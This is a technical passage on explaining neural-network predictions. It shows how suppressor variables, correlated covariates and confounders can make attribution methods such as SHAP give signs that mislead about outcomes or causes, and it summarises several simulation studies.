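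Keeping only the highest-ranked features does not solve the problem. If x₁ were s + 3d, the best predictor would be x₁ − 3x₂, and the suppressor would have the larger weight. Tests that remove a feature and measure the loss of accuracy don't reveal the problem either, because a network without x₂ predicts worse. In a simulation with planted suppressors, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that methods including SHAP, LRP, LIME and permutation importance failed to reject the suppressors.

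### Correct about the network, wrong about the outcome

A defender of these methods can reply that the scores are correct. The network's output does fall when x₂ rises and x₁ stays the same, so −1 is the true effect of x₂ on the output. An axiom behind integrated gradients requires a nonzero score when changing a single feature changes the output, so a method that always gave x₂ a score of zero would violate it.

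Haufe and colleagues do not dispute that x₂ has a nonzero weight. They object to what people infer from it. In their view, the usual purposes of explanations, such as checking a model against expert knowledge or finding new scientific relationships, require that a feature counts as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. They also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature, since the output of x₁ − x₂ is statistically independent of x₂. The two sides have different comparisons in mind:

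| Comparison | Network's output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits x₂ in the input and leaves x₁ alone | Falls as x₂ rises | Does not change |
| The disturbance d increases, which raises both x₁ and x₂ | Does not change | Does not change |
| One group of people has a higher average x₂ than another | Same average | Same average |

The defenders' claim is about the first row, and the critics' claim is about the other two. The true effect of x₂ is −1 by one standard and 0 by the other, so researchers running a simulation study have to choose a standard before they can score a sign.

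The difference matters when someone acts on an explanation. Haufe and colleagues consider a hiring model that puts a nonzero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. The model may use the attribute as evidence about job performance or to remove the attribute's influence from another input, such as a test score. The weight alone does not show which. *Feature salience* (2026) describes a similar case with watermarked images. When the watermark carried no information about the class, the trained models performed equally well with and without it, so there was no reason to correct them. But one could not tell from the attributions whether a model was one of these or one that exploits a watermark as a shortcut.

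### Marginal and conditional replacement

Marginal replacement fills in absent features from the whole dataset, while conditional replacement uses only cases that match the present features. Either method can produce a misleading sign.

Take the function f = x₁, which ignores x₂, and let the two inputs be standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. With conditional replacement, knowing x₂ alone changes the expected output from 0 to 0.9x₂, because x₂ helps to predict x₁. If x₁ is already known, x₂ adds nothing. The average over the two orders is 0.45x₂, so an input that the function ignores gets a positive effect. The next table compares this function with two others:

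| Function | Slope of x₂'s scores, marginal | Slope of x₂'s scores, conditional | Slope of the output on x₂ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, with a correlation of 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 3x₁ − x₂, with a correlation of 0.9 | −1 | 0.76 | 1.7 |
| x₁ − x₂, with x₂ as a suppressor | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |

In these linear functions, the marginal scores reproduce the coefficient of x₂. The last column shows how the output differs between people with high and low x₂ when x₁ varies with it. The conditional scores lie between the two. In the second row, the conditional score has the opposite sign to the marginal score. Raising x₂ alone lowers the output, but people with a high x₂ usually have a high x₁ too, and therefore a higher output. In the third row, conditional replacement reduces the suppressor's effect without removing it.

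Marginal replacement gives the relevant sign for an audit of how a network responds when one entry in a form changes, but it can rely on unrealistic inputs. When x₁ is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, x₂ has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44. Half of the time, marginal replacement draws a value below zero, which is more than four standard deviations below that mean. The network has almost no training data there, so its output may be arbitrary.

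Conditional replacement suits an analyst who wants to know which measurements carry information about the prediction. It avoids the unrealistic inputs, but the analyst has to estimate how the features depend on one another, and a feature can receive credit that belongs to its correlates. Neither version shows what would happen to the outcome if someone changed the covariate in the real world.

Taking small steps from real observations partly solves this problem. The slope of the output with respect to x₂, measured at each row, uses only inputs close to the training data and does not attribute x₁'s effect to x₂. For the table's three functions, this slope is 0, −1 and −1. The suppressor still gets a negative effect, which is correct for the network.

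### How well networks separate correlated covariates

Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, used such slopes to test whether trained models assign an effect to the right one of two correlated covariates. Their average conditional effect (ACE) is

ACEⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ ∂f̂(xᵢ)/∂xⱼ

This is the derivative version of the average marginal effect. "Conditional" here means that the other inputs stay fixed, not that the method uses conditional replacement. The measure puts networks, trees and regression coefficients on one scale.

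The main simulation had five covariates and 1,000 rows. Only x₁ and x₃ affected the outcome, each with a coefficient of 1, and the noise was small. In one version all covariates were independent, and in the other x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9. A model that separates x₁ from x₂ should give x₁ an effect of 1 and x₂ an effect of 0.

The neural network, which had three hidden layers of 50 nodes, came close to this in both versions. The other machine-learning models underestimated the effects even with independent covariates. When the covariates were correlated, these models also attributed part of x₁'s effect to x₂, which Pichler and Hartig call causal spillover. It was strongest for random forests, followed by the elastic net (a linear regression with penalties on its coefficients) and boosted trees. Random forests leave out some covariates at each split, so they often have to use x₂ in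 place of x₁. Ordinary linear regression was unbiased, as expected for a linear formula.

The network achieved its good result without regularization. With dropout, which switches off random nodes during training, its biases were similar to those of the random forest and the elastic net. At a correlation of 0.99, even the unregularized network could not separate the two covariates as linear regression did. Pichler and Hartig also found that, under strong correlation, networks needed far more training to separate the effects than to predict reasonably well. Analysts who stop training when the prediction error levels off may therefore stop too early to estimate the effects correctly.

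Spillover can reverse a sign if the true effects differ in direction. For example, if two standardized covariates have a correlation of 0.9 and true coefficients of 1 and −0.2, a linear model with unlimited data recovers both coefficients. Adding a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared coefficients to the mean squared error changes the best coefficients to 0.68 and 0.08, so the second estimated effect is positive. This happens because the covariates rarely differ much, so the data contain little information about how to divide their joint effect. The penalized model misses only about 3% of the variation that the covariates explain, which would be hard to notice in real data.

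Pichler and Hartig also tested smaller samples, with 100 weakly correlated covariates and 50, 100 or 600 rows. All the machine-learning models underestimated the true effect of 1, more so with fewer rows. Networks and the elastic net had the smallest bias. Effect estimates were somewhat less accurate when settings were chosen for accurate prediction than when they were chosen for accurate effects, but only the first choice is possible with real data.

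In a separate test, the outcome contained the interaction x₁x₂ with a coefficient of 1. Among the models that had to learn the interaction from the data, the network without dropout had the lowest bias. More rows reduced the bias, and a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂ increased it. x₁x₂ then has a correlation of 0.95 with x₁², so a model can easily fit an interaction as a curved main effect, or the reverse.

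These results support reading average effects from networks when correlation is high but not extreme and regularization is light. However, they cover only linear effects and a single product term, and Pichler and Hartig report bias rather than sign agreement.

### An input that switches another input's effect

A test of the parameter encoder neural network (PENN) also involves correlation. Pfitzinger (2021) designed PENN for economics in *An Interpretable Neural Network for Parameter Inference*. PENN computes a separate set of regression coefficients for every row and multiplies them by that row's inputs. Many sets of coefficients would give the same predictions, so a penalty in training keeps the coefficients similar for similar rows. PENN also estimates each coefficient's uncertainty.

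The simulated outcome was

y = 5 sin(x₁) · x₁ + τ(x₂) · x₃ + noise

where τ is 5 if x₂ exceeds 0.5, −5 if x₂ is below −0.5, and 0 in between. Pfitzinger says that x₂ has no direct effect and assigns the whole second term to x₃. PENN came close to reproducing this division. For an ordinary network trained on the same data, SHAP tended to divide the term equally between x₂ and x₃, which counted as an error.

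As with the earlier product x₁·x₂, exact Shapley values split this term equally, so at x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1 each input gets 2.5 of the 5. It is debatable whether this is a mistake, because when x₃ is 1, moving x₂ from −1 to 1 raises the outcome by 10, which a score of zero for x₂ would hide. The test also favours PENN because it defines the correct answer in the form PENN uses, a coefficient times an input.

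SHAP divided the credit for an interaction even when the inputs were independent, so correlation did not cause the division. Raising the correlation among the three inputs changed each method's accuracy only slightly. The ordinary network predicted new data about as well as PENN did, so the difference came from the explanation method. The simulation therefore shows how SHAP shares credit for an interaction but provides little evidence about suppressors.

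### Detecting interactions among correlated covariates

*SAILS*, a method published by Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues in June 2026, looks for interactions in the local slopes of a model. It relies on the fact that, at a fixed value of x₁, the slope in x₁ can differ between rows only if x₁ interacts with another variable. For the function x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂, its slope in x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂. Among rows with x₁ near 0.5, this slope is about 0.75 + 0.5x₂, so x₂ accounts for all the variation.

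The method works in three steps:

1. Divide the range of x₁ into intervals, and compute for each row how much the output changes between the two ends of its interval.
2. In each interval, fit an additive model that predicts these changes from the other covariates.
3. Test whether each covariate's curve is flat, and combine the results across intervals.

The curves also show direction. In the example, the curve for x₂ rises by 0.5 per unit, so a higher x₂ makes the effect of x₁ more positive.

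Heiß and colleagues tested the method on a formula with nine covariates between −1 and 1. Five interacted with x₁ in different ways, including x₁x₂, x₁²x₄ and sin(πx₁x₆), and three had no effect. They drew 1,000 rows and repeated each setting 30 times. With independent covariates and only pairwise interactions, the method found the interacting covariates with very few false positives.

Detection remained reliable when some covariates had correlations of up to 0.85 with x₁. The irrelevant covariate x₇ had a correlation of 0.85 with x₁ and 0.80 with x₄, so it could have been mistaken for x₄, which does interact with x₁, but the method correctly classified it as non-interacting. Recovering the form of an interaction was harder. The method could not check whether the interaction between x₁ and x₄ was a product of two curves, because rows with low x₁ and rows with high x₁ had no values of x₄ in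 common.

Two further settings added interactions among three or more covariates, which the additive models in step 2 cannot represent. Adding x₁x₂x₃ did little harm. With the more complicated terms cos(πx₁x₂x₄) and x₁²x₅x₆², the results for a weak interaction became slightly less certain, and the method produced slightly more false positives. The plotted shapes mixed the pairwise and larger interactions.

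These results come from the true formula, so they contain no training error. Heiß and colleagues also applied SAILS to four kinds of trained model: an additive model with the correct interactions, boosted trees restricted to those interactions, unrestricted boosted trees, and a support vector machine. They did not test a neural network. In the first setting, the four models explained between 80% and 82% of the variation in new data, close to the maximum possible 83%, but according to SAILS they had learned different forms of interaction. For the support vector machine, SAILS often reported interactions with every covariate. Nobody knows which of these interactions the machine had learned, so they could be errors of the model or of SAILS.

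### Predictive and causal signs

An exact explanation of a network that predicts perfectly can still give an input a sign that differs from its causal effect. This can happen when the outcome influences one of the inputs. In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, a high body-mass index (BMI) raises the risk of diabetes, and both affect two measures of blood sugar. Among patients with the same blood sugar, a high BMI can make diabetes less likely because it is another possible explanation for the reading. The Shapley values for BMI were therefore negative, although BMI alone was positively associated with diabetes.

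Martin and Haufe propose a causal version, cc-Shapley. When it scores BMI, it treats the blood-sugar values as if someone had set them artificially, so they no longer provide evidence about diabetes. This gave BMI a positive effect and, in the breakfast example, gave carbohydrates an effect of zero. The analyst has to know or estimate which variables influence which, and the method needs new models for every set of features, so it does not scale to many covariates.

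Pichler and Hartig show the practical consequences with simulated data on smoking, diet and lung cancer. Models that also received lung volume, which played the same role as blood sugar in the BMI example, predicted better on data of the same kind. Models without it estimated the effect of smoking with less bias and predicted better in a simulated clinical trial, where the correlations had changed.

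Leaving out an input can also reverse a sign. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to severely ill patients, and the drug reduces deaths in every group:

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 severe cases | 240 of 800 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| 1,000 mild cases | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All 2,000 | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

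A network that receives only the treatment predicts a risk of death 9 percentage points higher for patients who take the drug. The prediction is accurate, because treated patients die more often, and a faithful explanation will show the positive sign. Severity is a confounder because it influences both treatment and death. If the network also receives severity, the predicted effect of the drug becomes −10 points for severe cases and −5 for mild ones. If nothing else influences both treatment and death, giving the drug to all 2,000 patients instead of none would lower mortality from 25% to 17.5%. The positive sign helps an insurer estimate the risk of treated patients, but a doctor who relied on it would withhold a drug that saves lives.
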